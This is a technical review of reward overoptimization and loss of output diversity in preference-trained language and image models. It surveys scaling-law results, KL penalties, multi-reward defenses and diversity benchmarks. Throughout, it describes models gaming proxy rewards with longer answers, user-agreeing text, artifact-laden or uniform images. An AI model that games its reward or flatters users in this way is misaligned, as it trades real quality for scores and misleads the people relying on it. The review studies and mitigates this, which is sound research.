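Pushing a model further in the direction of its preference training helps only while the score used in that training, called the proxy reward, still agrees with what people want. The proxy reward can be a reward model's rating, an automatic check or, in DPO, the implicit reward. It stands in for the gold reward, which is ideally people's own judgment. Reward overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

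### Overfitting, wrong rewards and noise

Overfitting and overoptimization can look similar. An overfitted model does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones, while an overoptimized model gets high proxy scores on new prompts too, so testing it on them with the same scorer doesn't reveal the problem. Detecting overoptimization requires a second measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) pairs each reward model for text with an external benchmark, and treats a rising reward-model score with a falling benchmark score as the sign of reward hacking.

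A reward can also be wrong from the start. In one experiment, *PRDP* (2024) trains an image generator on an aesthetic score computed from the image without the prompt, so from the first update the generator loses no reward for ignoring the prompt. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) counts a reward as misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective, which must be true of almost every proxy. By their account, hacking begins only when optimization shifts the model toward outputs that score higher but are worse. Stopping training earlier can prevent that shift, but the aesthetic score would still ignore the prompt.

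Normally distributed random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain a fall in the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes a proxy that equals a normally distributed gold reward plus independent normal noise. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, outputs with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold reward of 2, and outputs with a proxy score of 6 have an average of 3. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but the gold reward keeps rising. A decline needs another cause, such as occasional very large errors or a kind of output that the proxy consistently overrates.

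### The curves for language models

Asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the larger model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

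For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and R is the gain over that model. The β in this formula is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the coefficient β in DPO. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 4.2 at d = 10, peaks at 5.0 near d = 20 and drops to 3.1 at d = 40. Near d = 55 nothing is left of it. In general the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), so small changes in β matter a great deal. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 to 55 and more than doubles its height. In the actual fits, α could stay the same for proxies of every size, and β alone accounted for the differences between them.

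The formula for best-of-n sampling was R(d) = d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven settings of the coefficient that limits how far a model moves from its reference. As the gold reward, they used the model's win rate against the dataset's own summaries, as judged by GPT-4. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference.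 When this limit was weak, many runs peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow Gao's exact formula. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined at all. Neither the training loss nor how accurately DPO's implicit reward ranked pairs predicted the win rate well, so a developer who watched only those two measures would miss the peak.

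Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first improved as preferred answers became less probable, and got worse only later. Some likelihood displacement therefore seems to be a normal part of useful DPO training, and may not by itself indicate overoptimization.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy safer to optimize, but found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published one in September 2026. The achievable gain grows roughly as

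√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence from the initial model.

The derivation treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the data give information about roughly 2pM candidates for it. The best of n normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and no method can use the comparisons to do better than pick the best candidate. A separate argument limits the gain from a KL budget to σ√(2K). Together,

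gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9σ, even with a KL budget above 7.6. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit only to 4.45σ. If the theory is right, the safe amount of optimization grows very slowly with the size of the preference dataset.

For the test, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold labels and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. They then measured the peak gold reward across all values of n in best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Across all proxy sizes, with and without noise in the labels, √log M explained between about 95% and 99%.

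The formula fits the results impressively well, but the experiments test only part of it. They test how the height of the peak depends on the data, not how the gold reward falls beyond it. Plain log M also fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels. Every increase in M also added new prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. The study involved no language model training, and the alternatives to best-of-n only reweighted answers that the original model had already written.

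### Rewards for images

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of image rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, but their generator, Janus-Pro, is an autoregressive model that produces images as tokens, not a diffusion model. They trained it on HPS, on the object detector Grounding DINO, on a vision-language model that checks whether an image matches its prompt, and on HPS and the detector together. Most scores rose only if they measured something close to the training reward. Training on HPS produced garish colors and made images match the prompt less accurately. Training on the detector or the vision-language model produced plain scenes built around the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores.

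The one failure common to all four setups was broken structure, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets, and a human body merging into a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image had such artifacts and the other had none. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs and a standard aesthetic scorer did so in 42%, so neither was useful for telling the two apart. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68%. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

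These results show that the rewards have a blind spot, but it is less clear whether training on them made the model worse overall. On WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades, HPS training raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism from 0.36 to 0.45, and its prompt consistency and aesthetics scores also rose. For the larger model, realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42, while aesthetics rose from 0.55 to 0.65. Only the larger model's final scores show the pattern of overoptimization, and they had more room to fall because it started from a much higher level.

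The closest diffusion counterpart to Gao's experiment is in *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). *GRPO-Guard* trained two flow-matching models online on a single proxy reward, with no KL penalty, and tracked other scores during training. Its gold score is the average of HPSv2 (version 2 of HPS), ImageReward and UnifiedReward (a scorer built on a vision-language model). The generator's gold score before this training is set to 1. DanceGRPO is closely related to Flow-GRPO.

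| Model and training | Proxy | Proxy score before and after | Gold score after | Gold score with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.63, 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text rendering | 0.58, 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 21.5, 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.63, 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
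| Flux.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text rendering | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

With the two rule-based proxies, the gold score fell while the proxy score rose, as in language models. With PickScore as the proxy, the gold score rose by 16%, but the images from that run had distorted bodies and nearly the same face for every random seed. The gold score did not reflect these defects, most likely because the reward models it is built from, HPSv2 and ImageReward, were trained on the same kind of human choices as PickScore and share its weaknesses. This problem cannot arise in Gao's synthetic experiment, which defines the large reward model's scores as the ground truth.

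GRPO-Guard attributes reward overoptimization to the limit that GRPO puts on the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a denoising step. Wang and colleagues found that this ratio tends to lie below 1, so the upper limit almost never takes effect and updates toward high-scoring images go unchecked. They recenter the ratio and even out the gradients across noise levels. They also present the negative average log-ratio in their formula for the bias as a difference from language models. This alone can't separate the two kinds of model, because under the old model the average log-ratio is minus a KL divergence for any two distributions, including distributions over tokens. The evidence for their method is stronger than their explanation. Gold scores improved in all five comparisons at similar proxy scores, and human raters preferred the method's images, though part of the gain may come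 from the learning rate, which was a third of the baseline's on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The result also depends on the scorer. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from a diffusion model, so it can score the compressed image without decoding it into pixels. They used it as the proxy reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium online and held out PickScore as the gold reward. Both scores rose at first, but in longer runs PickScore stalled or fell while the proxy leveled off or fluctuated. By step 780 the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts mentioned none and drifting toward an animated style whenever the prompt didn't ask for realism.

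### Combining several rewards

One defense against overoptimization is to train on the average of several rewards, which works to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose two reward models each give a score of 6 to an image that exploits neither of them. An image that exploits only one may score 9 and 2, for a lower average of 5.5. But if neither model detects malformed hands, an image with a malformed hand may score 8 and 7, for a higher average of 7.5.

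Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that adding a second reward delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When they trained on GenEval alone, the model soon produced images with the right objects but no background. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes, but the shortcuts returned with enough training. Among Hong's runs, the combination of HPS and the object detector was also the steadiest, but its images still had artifacts.

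How well a scorer agrees with people probably matters as much as the number of scorers. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimized a generator for CLIP alone. In their tests, CLIP predicted only 60% of human choices, while another scorer, HP, predicted 88%. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Because an average can hide large losses, they suggest counting the images that beat the original on every score. By this measure, their method improved 48% of images on two scores and only 17% on all four.

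The theory proposed by Ba and colleagues is harder to accept. They argue that reward hacking arises because existing methods push all prompts toward one global target, although some prompts allow much higher rewards than others. In the loss they print, however, the target is a constant from which the rewards are subtracted, so it has no effect on the gradient. When the reward for a prompt is near its ceiling, the model plausibly has only shortcuts left to find, but that would be true with any target or none.

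A more specific remedy is to add a scorer that detects the known failure. Hong and colleagues took about 200 images with and without artifacts and used a program to refine the question that a vision-language model answers about each image. The resulting scorer picked the clean image in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro model's realism on WISE from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered its aesthetic score. The October 2026 work on evolving penalties applies a similar idea to text. A large language model looks for new exploits during training and proposes a penalty for each.

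### The effect of a KL penalty

The standard safeguard in both fields is a penalty on the distance from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that it had no benefit over stopping training early. The penalty raised the proxy score a language model reached at a given KL divergence, but the gold reward depended only on the divergence. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

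Liang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about diffusion models in May 2026. With the penalty, the reward rose more slowly, but once a penalized run reached the same reward as an unpenalized one, its images showed much the same reward hacking. Liu and colleagues also write that the penalty delays reward hacking.

The two findings differ slightly because Gao compared runs at equal distance and Liang compared them at equal proxy score. In Gao's experiments, a penalized model reaches a given proxy score at a smaller distance. Beyond the peak, a smaller distance means a higher gold reward, so the penalized model should be better at equal proxy scores. Liang and colleagues saw no such advantage, but they judged by looking at samples and may have missed a modest one.

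Some evidence from images favors the penalty. *PRDP* reports that a weak penalty let the aesthetic score rise at the expense of HPSv2 and PickScore, which were not used in training, while a strong one improved the aesthetic score and preserved the match with the prompt. This shows that a penalty can stop a run at a good point, but an unpenalized run might have passed through the same point earlier. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) compares Flow-GRPO models trained on PickScore. The model with a penalty has a PickScore of 23.31 and an ImageReward of 1.28, and the one without has 23.41 and 1.24. These differences are too small to show whether the penalty helps. The same paper's adaptive penalty is better evidence in favor of penalties, since it reduced the number of blank white backgrounds under another online method while the reward stayed high.

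A penalty for moving away from the reference model can also do harm. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of training against automatic checkers, a strong penalty cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The checker accepted some wrong answers, but in this setting training was making those answers rarer, and the penalty pulled the model back to its original mix of answers. The penalty helps only if the reference model's answers are better than those that training would otherwise produce.

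According to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the same penalty weight leads to widely different results in different diffusion architectures, so a value that works for one model is a poor guide for another.

### Whether offline Diffusion-DPO overoptimizes

Nearly all the image results above come from online training, which reinforces any new image that the scorer overrates. Offline Diffusion-DPO doesn't score new images, so it can't discover exploits by trial and error. It can still learn a bias from the preference pairs and exaggerate it beyond what the annotators would have liked.

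Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2025), in *SEE-DPO*, report reward hacking in diffusion models under prolonged DPO, and name Diffusion-DPO among the methods at risk. To counter this, they flatten the reference distribution so that the trained model explores more. They plot PickScore and an aesthetic score during training. However, they train online with a DPO loss. In each round, the current model generates new images, a reward model ranks them, and they add the ranked images to the training data. Their user study, on 300 prompts, compares finished models, so it can't show when quality began to fall.

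Fu and colleagues' longer runs of Diffusion-DPO are better evidence. The preference margin (the proxy) kept rising while reward models' scores for new images (a stand-in for gold) eventually fell, as happens in overoptimization. But the denoising errors also rose, so the model may have been losing its ability to denoise rather than exploiting a quirk in people's choices.

Kang and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO did far worse at a fivefold higher learning rate. The faster run may have passed a peak, or it may have broken down. The present evidence shows that offline Diffusion-DPO can be trained for too long, but most published models change so little that their training probably stops well before that point. In language models, where the steps are larger, offline DPO passes its peak within a single epoch. The proper test would be to have people judge images from successive stages of training,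 but no published study of an offline run seems to have done this.

### Why there is no matching curve for diffusion models

Gao's law relates reward to the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original. Developers can estimate this divergence for a language model from the exact probabilities of sampled texts. Exact probabilities aren't available for a diffusion model's images, so image researchers compute and penalize the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps. *DPOK* (2023) includes a proof that this sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' distributions of final images.

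An upper limit on the divergence is adequate as a penalty but poorly suited to a graph. If the sum over steps is 400, d could be 20, the peak in the made-up example, or close to 0, because two models can produce the same pictures by different paths. The gap between the limit and the true value may also change during training, which would distort the curve in unknown ways. Flow matching's deterministic sampler allows only one outcome at each step, so the divergence becomes infinite as soon as two predictions differ.

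No study seems to have plotted gold reward against KL divergence for a diffusion model. GRPO-Guard's curves come closest, but their horizontal axis is training steps. A step doesn't correspond to a fixed change in KL divergence, so the position of a peak can't be compared with one in Gao's graphs.

There are two ways around this. One is to plot the gold reward against the proxy score, which is available for any model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look much more alike on this axis than on the KL axis, where reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same gain. The other is to use best-of-n sampling, whose KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n for any generator, provided no two outputs tie for the top score. For n = 1,000, that is 5.9. Developers could therefore draw a curve like Gao's for images, and check the new law on preference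 data, without computing likelihoods.

### Length in text, style in pictures

The best-documented bias in text is length. People often prefer more thorough answers, and models learn to write longer ones whether or not there is more to say. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicted DPO's implicit reward. Length predicted the reward better in small models than in large ones, and better in models that had to stay close to their reference model. They interpret this to mean that a model with little room to change learns the simplest feature that separates the pairs. If this carries over to images, Diffusion-DPO's tiny steps would not protect against bias, because color and contrast are easy to learn.

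Length is easy to count and therefore to correct for, but the correction didn't stop overoptimization. Win rates still rose and then fell, and at small distances from the reference model, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. Other biases replace length, such as agreeing with the user or using an authoritative tone.

An image generator fills a canvas of fixed size, so whatever raises the score has to displace something else. When Wang and colleagues trained on text rendering without their remedy, lettering took up a growing share of the image until little else was left. Rewards that check for objects squeeze out the background in the same way. Rewards trained on human taste mostly change the surface look of the image instead, producing saturated color under HPS, high contrast, or a few recurring styles. Bright, empty backgrounds also appear, though there is less evidence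 for a general bias toward overexposed pictures.

Saturation and brightness are as easy to measure as length, and a developer could subtract their influence from a reward in the same way. An animated style or an unrequested person is harder to measure. Each such image may also be good on its own, in which case the bias is visible only across many images.

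## Mode collapse and the loss of diversity

Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for several ways a model's outputs can become too similar. A preference-trained model can show one of these without the others.

### Four meanings of mode collapse

Mode collapse most often means a loss of variety among the outputs for one prompt. Someone who asks an image generator fifty times for a doctor at work may get the same woman in the same corridor every time. Researchers test for this by generating several outputs per prompt and measuring how much they differ.

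A house style can be detected only by comparing pictures from many different prompts. Pictures of a doctor, a fisherman and a queen may all show smooth skin and golden light, even if fifty pictures of the doctor have fifty different layouts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues tested language models in 2023 and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback had reduced variety both among responses to the same prompt and across different prompts.

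Mode collapse can also mean lost coverage of the training data, where the model no longer makes some kinds of images it learned in pretraining, whatever the prompt. Researchers look for this by comparing a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. Some lost coverage is welcome, since developers use preference training partly to stop the model from making bad images.

Finally, some loss of variety is intended, because the optimum of the training objective gives more probability to outputs with higher rewards. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures variety against a target. A model has collapsed if its outputs are more alike than the target's, and some fine-tuned language models are more varied than their target. In preference training, the reward and the reference model determine the target, so we can calculate how much narrowing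 to expect.

### How much narrowing the objective asks for

In the optimum from the derivation of DPO, the normalizer cancels from the ratio between two types of output, A and B:

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose an image generator makes studio portraits and outdoor portraits equally often, and the studio portraits have a reward that is higher by 0.2. At β = 0.1 the last factor is e² ≈ 7.4, so the optimal model makes 88% studio portraits and 12% outdoor ones. At β = 0.05 the factor is e⁴ ≈ 55, and the shares are 98% and 2%. (The much larger β in Diffusion-DPO is on a different scale.)

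Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.2 means that people choose the studio portrait in only 55% of comparisons. This slight preference leads to nearly uniform output even though the training worked as intended. A developer who wants more variety has to change the reward or β, because a better training algorithm would only get closer to the same narrow optimum.

A common summary of such shares is the effective number of types, which is the exponential of their entropy. It is 2 for two equal shares, 1.44 for shares of 88% and 12%, and 1.09 for shares of 98% and 2%.

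Under the same formula, preference training can also increase variety. If 99% of the original model's portraits are studio shots and the outdoor ones have the higher reward, again by 0.2, then at β = 0.1 the outdoor share rises from 1% to 7%. Whether preference training narrows a model therefore depends on whether the reward favors the images the model already produces most often.

Preference optimization often reduces the diversity of a language model's text. In their 2025 work on Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, Zhang and colleagues described a typicality bias, in which annotators tend to favor answers that are likely under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a perfectly estimated reward still contains this bias, and that more preference data doesn't remove it.

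If the bias adds α log π_ref to the reward, the tilting formula makes the optimal probabilities of equally good answers proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + α/β. If two such answers have shares of 60% and 40% under π_ref and α is 0.2, annotators choose the more typical one in only 52% of comparisons. At β = 0.1 the power is 3 and the shares become 77% and 23%. At β = 0.05 the power is 5 and the shares become 88% and 12%. Nobody seems to have measured a comparable bias for images, where the exact likelihoods needed for the test aren't available.

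When β is zero, there is no penalty for leaving the reference model, and all the probability goes to the best type, however small its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. A KL penalty only counteracts that goal, and developers must tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that good outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards.

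Another approach changes the preference data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods for text, including DivPO, which filters for answers that are good but rare. In terms of the formula, this gives rare answers a higher reward and so changes the target.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

A popular argument holds that offline and online training should differ in how much variety they destroy. It starts from the fact that the KL divergence between a target p* and a model p depends on their order:

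forward: KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* log(p*/p)

reverse: KL(p ‖ p*) = Σ p log(p/p*)

The forward divergence averages over outputs of the target, so it is large if the model leaves any of them out. The reverse divergence averages over outputs of the model. It has no terms for missing outputs, but it is large if the model produces things that the target avoids. Suppose the target consists of 49.95% studio portraits, 49.95% outdoor portraits and 0.1% ruined pictures. Two imperfect models compare as follows:

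| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Only studio portraits | infinite | 0.69 |
| 25% studio, 25% outdoor, 50% ruined | 0.69 | 2.76 |

The second model is better under the forward divergence, which researchers call mode-covering, and the first is better under the reverse divergence, which they call mode-seeking.

The derivation of DPO shows that maximizing reward with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL divergence. Li and colleagues, who developed DMPO, prove that Diffusion-DPO corresponds to a forward KL divergence. They replace the pair in the loss with K samples from the reference model, which turns the sigmoid into a softmax over all K. The loss then compares two distributions over the samples, one computed from the true rewards and one from the implicit rewards. As K grows, it becomes the forward KL divergence between the target and the model, up to a constant. The loss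 that developers compute in practice only approximates this limit.

If this is right, offline Diffusion-DPO should preserve more variety than online training. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small diffusion model that generates points in a plane. Of the preferred points, 60% formed one cluster and 40% formed another, and the dispreferred points lay elsewhere. After Diffusion-DPO, a sample of 2,000 points avoided the dispreferred region but was spread rather evenly over the rest. After DMPO, which minimizes a reverse divergence, the points gathered in the larger cluster.

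The prediction is weaker than it looks, because both divergences are zero when the model equals the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DMPO and Diffusion-DPO have the same optimum, which in the portrait example is 88% and 12%. The direction of the divergence therefore matters only if the model can't reach the target. A tiny network may be unable to reach it, but it is less clear that this is true of a generator with billions of parameters.

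The proof also assumes many samples from the reference model for every prompt. In practice, each comparison has two images, often from a model other than the reference. A forward divergence protects only the types of image that appear in the samples, so the model can still lose types that are missing from the dataset.

Li and colleagues list greater diversity among the benefits of DMPO, but their theory predicts the opposite. Their experiments on real image generators don't test this prediction, because they report many reward scores but no measure of diversity.

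### Image generators after online training

Image researchers noticed the trade-off early. In 2024, *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* attributed the loss of variety to reward hacking and proposed recovering some variety by blending the original model's predictions with the tuned model's during generation.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, built a test for house style called DivGenBench. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones. Every prompt contains a keyword for a particular variant, such as a black-and-white picture, and the scores measure how widely the images vary across prompts. Chen and colleagues trained Flux.1-dev with HPS as the reward. In the table, a lower score is better for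 faces and a higher one for everything else:

| Training of Flux.1-dev | HPS | Faces | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

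Flow-GRPO training reduced the range of styles by three quarters and the range of tones by more than half. Sample images showed nearly the same face for prompts about different people. Adding CLIP as a second reward raised the style diversity score to 0.133, still below the original model's.

DivGenBench prompts specify which variant to generate, so a low score also means that the model does not follow the prompt. The benchmark therefore detects a default style strong enough to override the prompt, but it could miss a milder one that appears only when the prompt leaves the style open.

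D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' own method, corrects the reward instead of limiting the training. They noticed that HPS gives a glossy image a lower score if the word "realistic" is added to the prompt. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a vector that shifts the scorer's representation of the prompt. They choose the vector that raises the adjusted score of the generator's images while the generator is fixed, then train the generator on that adjusted score. This plausibly works because the adjusted scorer already rates ordinary images highly, so making them glossier raises the score less. D²-Align also raised HPS by only about 60% as much as Flow-GRPO did, so part of its advantage in variety may come from optimizing that score less.

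Variety among images made from the same prompt can behave quite differently. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, trained the same generator on PickScore and made ten images for each test prompt. They measured the variety among these images in two ways. The first is the average distance between the images' features in DINOv2, a vision network that responds to what a picture shows. The second is the average logarithm of the distance between the compressed images, which depends more on layout and pixels.

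| Training of Flux.1-dev | PickScore | DINOv2 distance | Log distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.60 | 0.214 | −0.056 |
| Flow-GRPO | 24.21 | 0.209 | −0.107 |
| MixGRPO | 23.93 | 0.183 | −0.232 |
| TreeGRPO | 23.66 | 0.176 | −0.284 |
| GARDO | 23.96 | 0.212 | −0.060 |
| TMPO | 24.28 | 0.252 | 0.204 |

The log distance between compressed images is already negative for the original model, so the change from that model is more informative than the negative value that Li, Zhu and colleagues treat as a sign of collapse. The typical distance between two images shrank by 5% with Flow-GRPO and by 20% with TreeGRPO, and grew by 30% with TMPO.

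Flow-GRPO, MixGRPO and TreeGRPO all maximize reward with the same KL coefficient, so in theory all three minimize a reverse KL divergence. Yet their loss of diversity, measured by DINOv2 distance, ranges from 2% to 18%, and the method with the highest PickScore lost the least. The direction of the KL divergence can't explain these differences, so details of sampling and training evidently matter a great deal.

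The explanation for TMPO's success has a similar weakness. TMPO generates 27 images per prompt, turns their rewards into target shares q_i, and compares these with the shares p_i implied by the model's own probabilities. An image's advantage is log(q_i/p_i), so good images that the model seldom makes are strongly reinforced. Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that TMPO covers all good types of image because the average advantage, weighted by q_i, is a forward KL divergence. But training draws the images from the model, which in effect weights them by p_i. The average is then the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising it reduces that divergence, as in the other online methods. TMPO does produce more varied images, but probably for some other reason.

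### Offline training and distance from real photographs

There is much less evidence on offline Diffusion-DPO. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared it with their geometry-aware method, which gives more weight to errors in sensitive directions. They measured variety during training by the average LPIPS distance (a learned measure of how different two pictures look) between images for the same prompt, and by the variance of DINO features. On both measures, Diffusion-DPO produced less variety than their method throughout training, and the gap widened over time. They interpret this as a gradual contraction toward a few rewarded types.

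A steady decline in diversity would be some evidence against the claim that Diffusion-DPO favors coverage, but it wouldn't refute it, since the target distribution itself may be narrow. The experiment also has no online method for comparison.

For coverage of real images, Wang, Wang and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between 50,000 generated images and photographs from the COCO dataset. FID describes each set by the mean and spread of its features in a vision network. With a single feature it would be

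FID = (μ_gen − μ_real)² + (s_gen − s_real)²

where μ is the mean and s the standard deviation. Lower is better. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID generally rose during training with Diffusion-DPO and three related methods, most of all with Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL it rose as well. With the geometry-aware method it fell from about 20 to 16.65 on the smaller model.

FID can rise without a loss of coverage. If the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a model that keeps the mean but halves the spread loses variety and has an FID of 0.25. A model that keeps the full spread but shifts every image by 0.5 has the same FID, even though it has changed only the images' look and not their variety.

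Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in FID to images becoming less realistic. Another possible cause is the difference between the two sets of prompts. COCO consists of everyday photographs, while users of Pick-a-Pic often ask for fantasy scenes and digital art. A model trained on their choices may make street scenes look polished, which would raise FID even if the model still covered every kind of street. FID fell with the geometry-aware method, so preference training doesn't have to raise it. Measuring realism and coverage separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

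No published study seems to compare offline Diffusion-DPO with online training on the same generator, with the same measure of variety and at the same reward, so the prediction from the direction of the KL divergence is untested for images. Online methods have clearly reduced variety in several experiments, but they also raised the reward much further than Diffusion-DPO usually does, and a larger gain in reward would likely reduce variety more with either divergence.

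### Where language models lose variety

The proof about forward KL doesn't depend on denoising, so it should apply to language models too, and there researchers can follow a model through all its training stages. Karouzos and colleagues did this for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

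| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

This appears to contradict the prediction, since DPO removed more variety than reinforcement learning in both versions that used it. But the stages run in sequence, so later ones have less variety left to remove. The online rewards were also mostly automatic checks of correct answers, not human preferences. RL-Zero had no relevant reward for creative writing, where it kept all its variety and did no better than the base model. The loss could be large where the reward did apply. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct version removed 37% of the base model's variety.

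The largest losses came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preferences. The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute the losses more to the data than to the method. The comparison is imperfect, because fine-tuning of the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and restored some of the variety that model had lost.

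Part of the loss in diversity comes from models making fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming tasks. In creative writing, both final models wrote stories that were more alike than the base model's, but they won more than 97% of comparisons with it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent study of finished models, put 100 open-ended requests to each model 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The main comparison covers only finished models, so it can't show how much of the sameness comes from preference training.

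Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question the threshold. Jiang, Chai and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Neither study has human answers for comparison.

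In their reanalysis, models still repeated themselves. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86.

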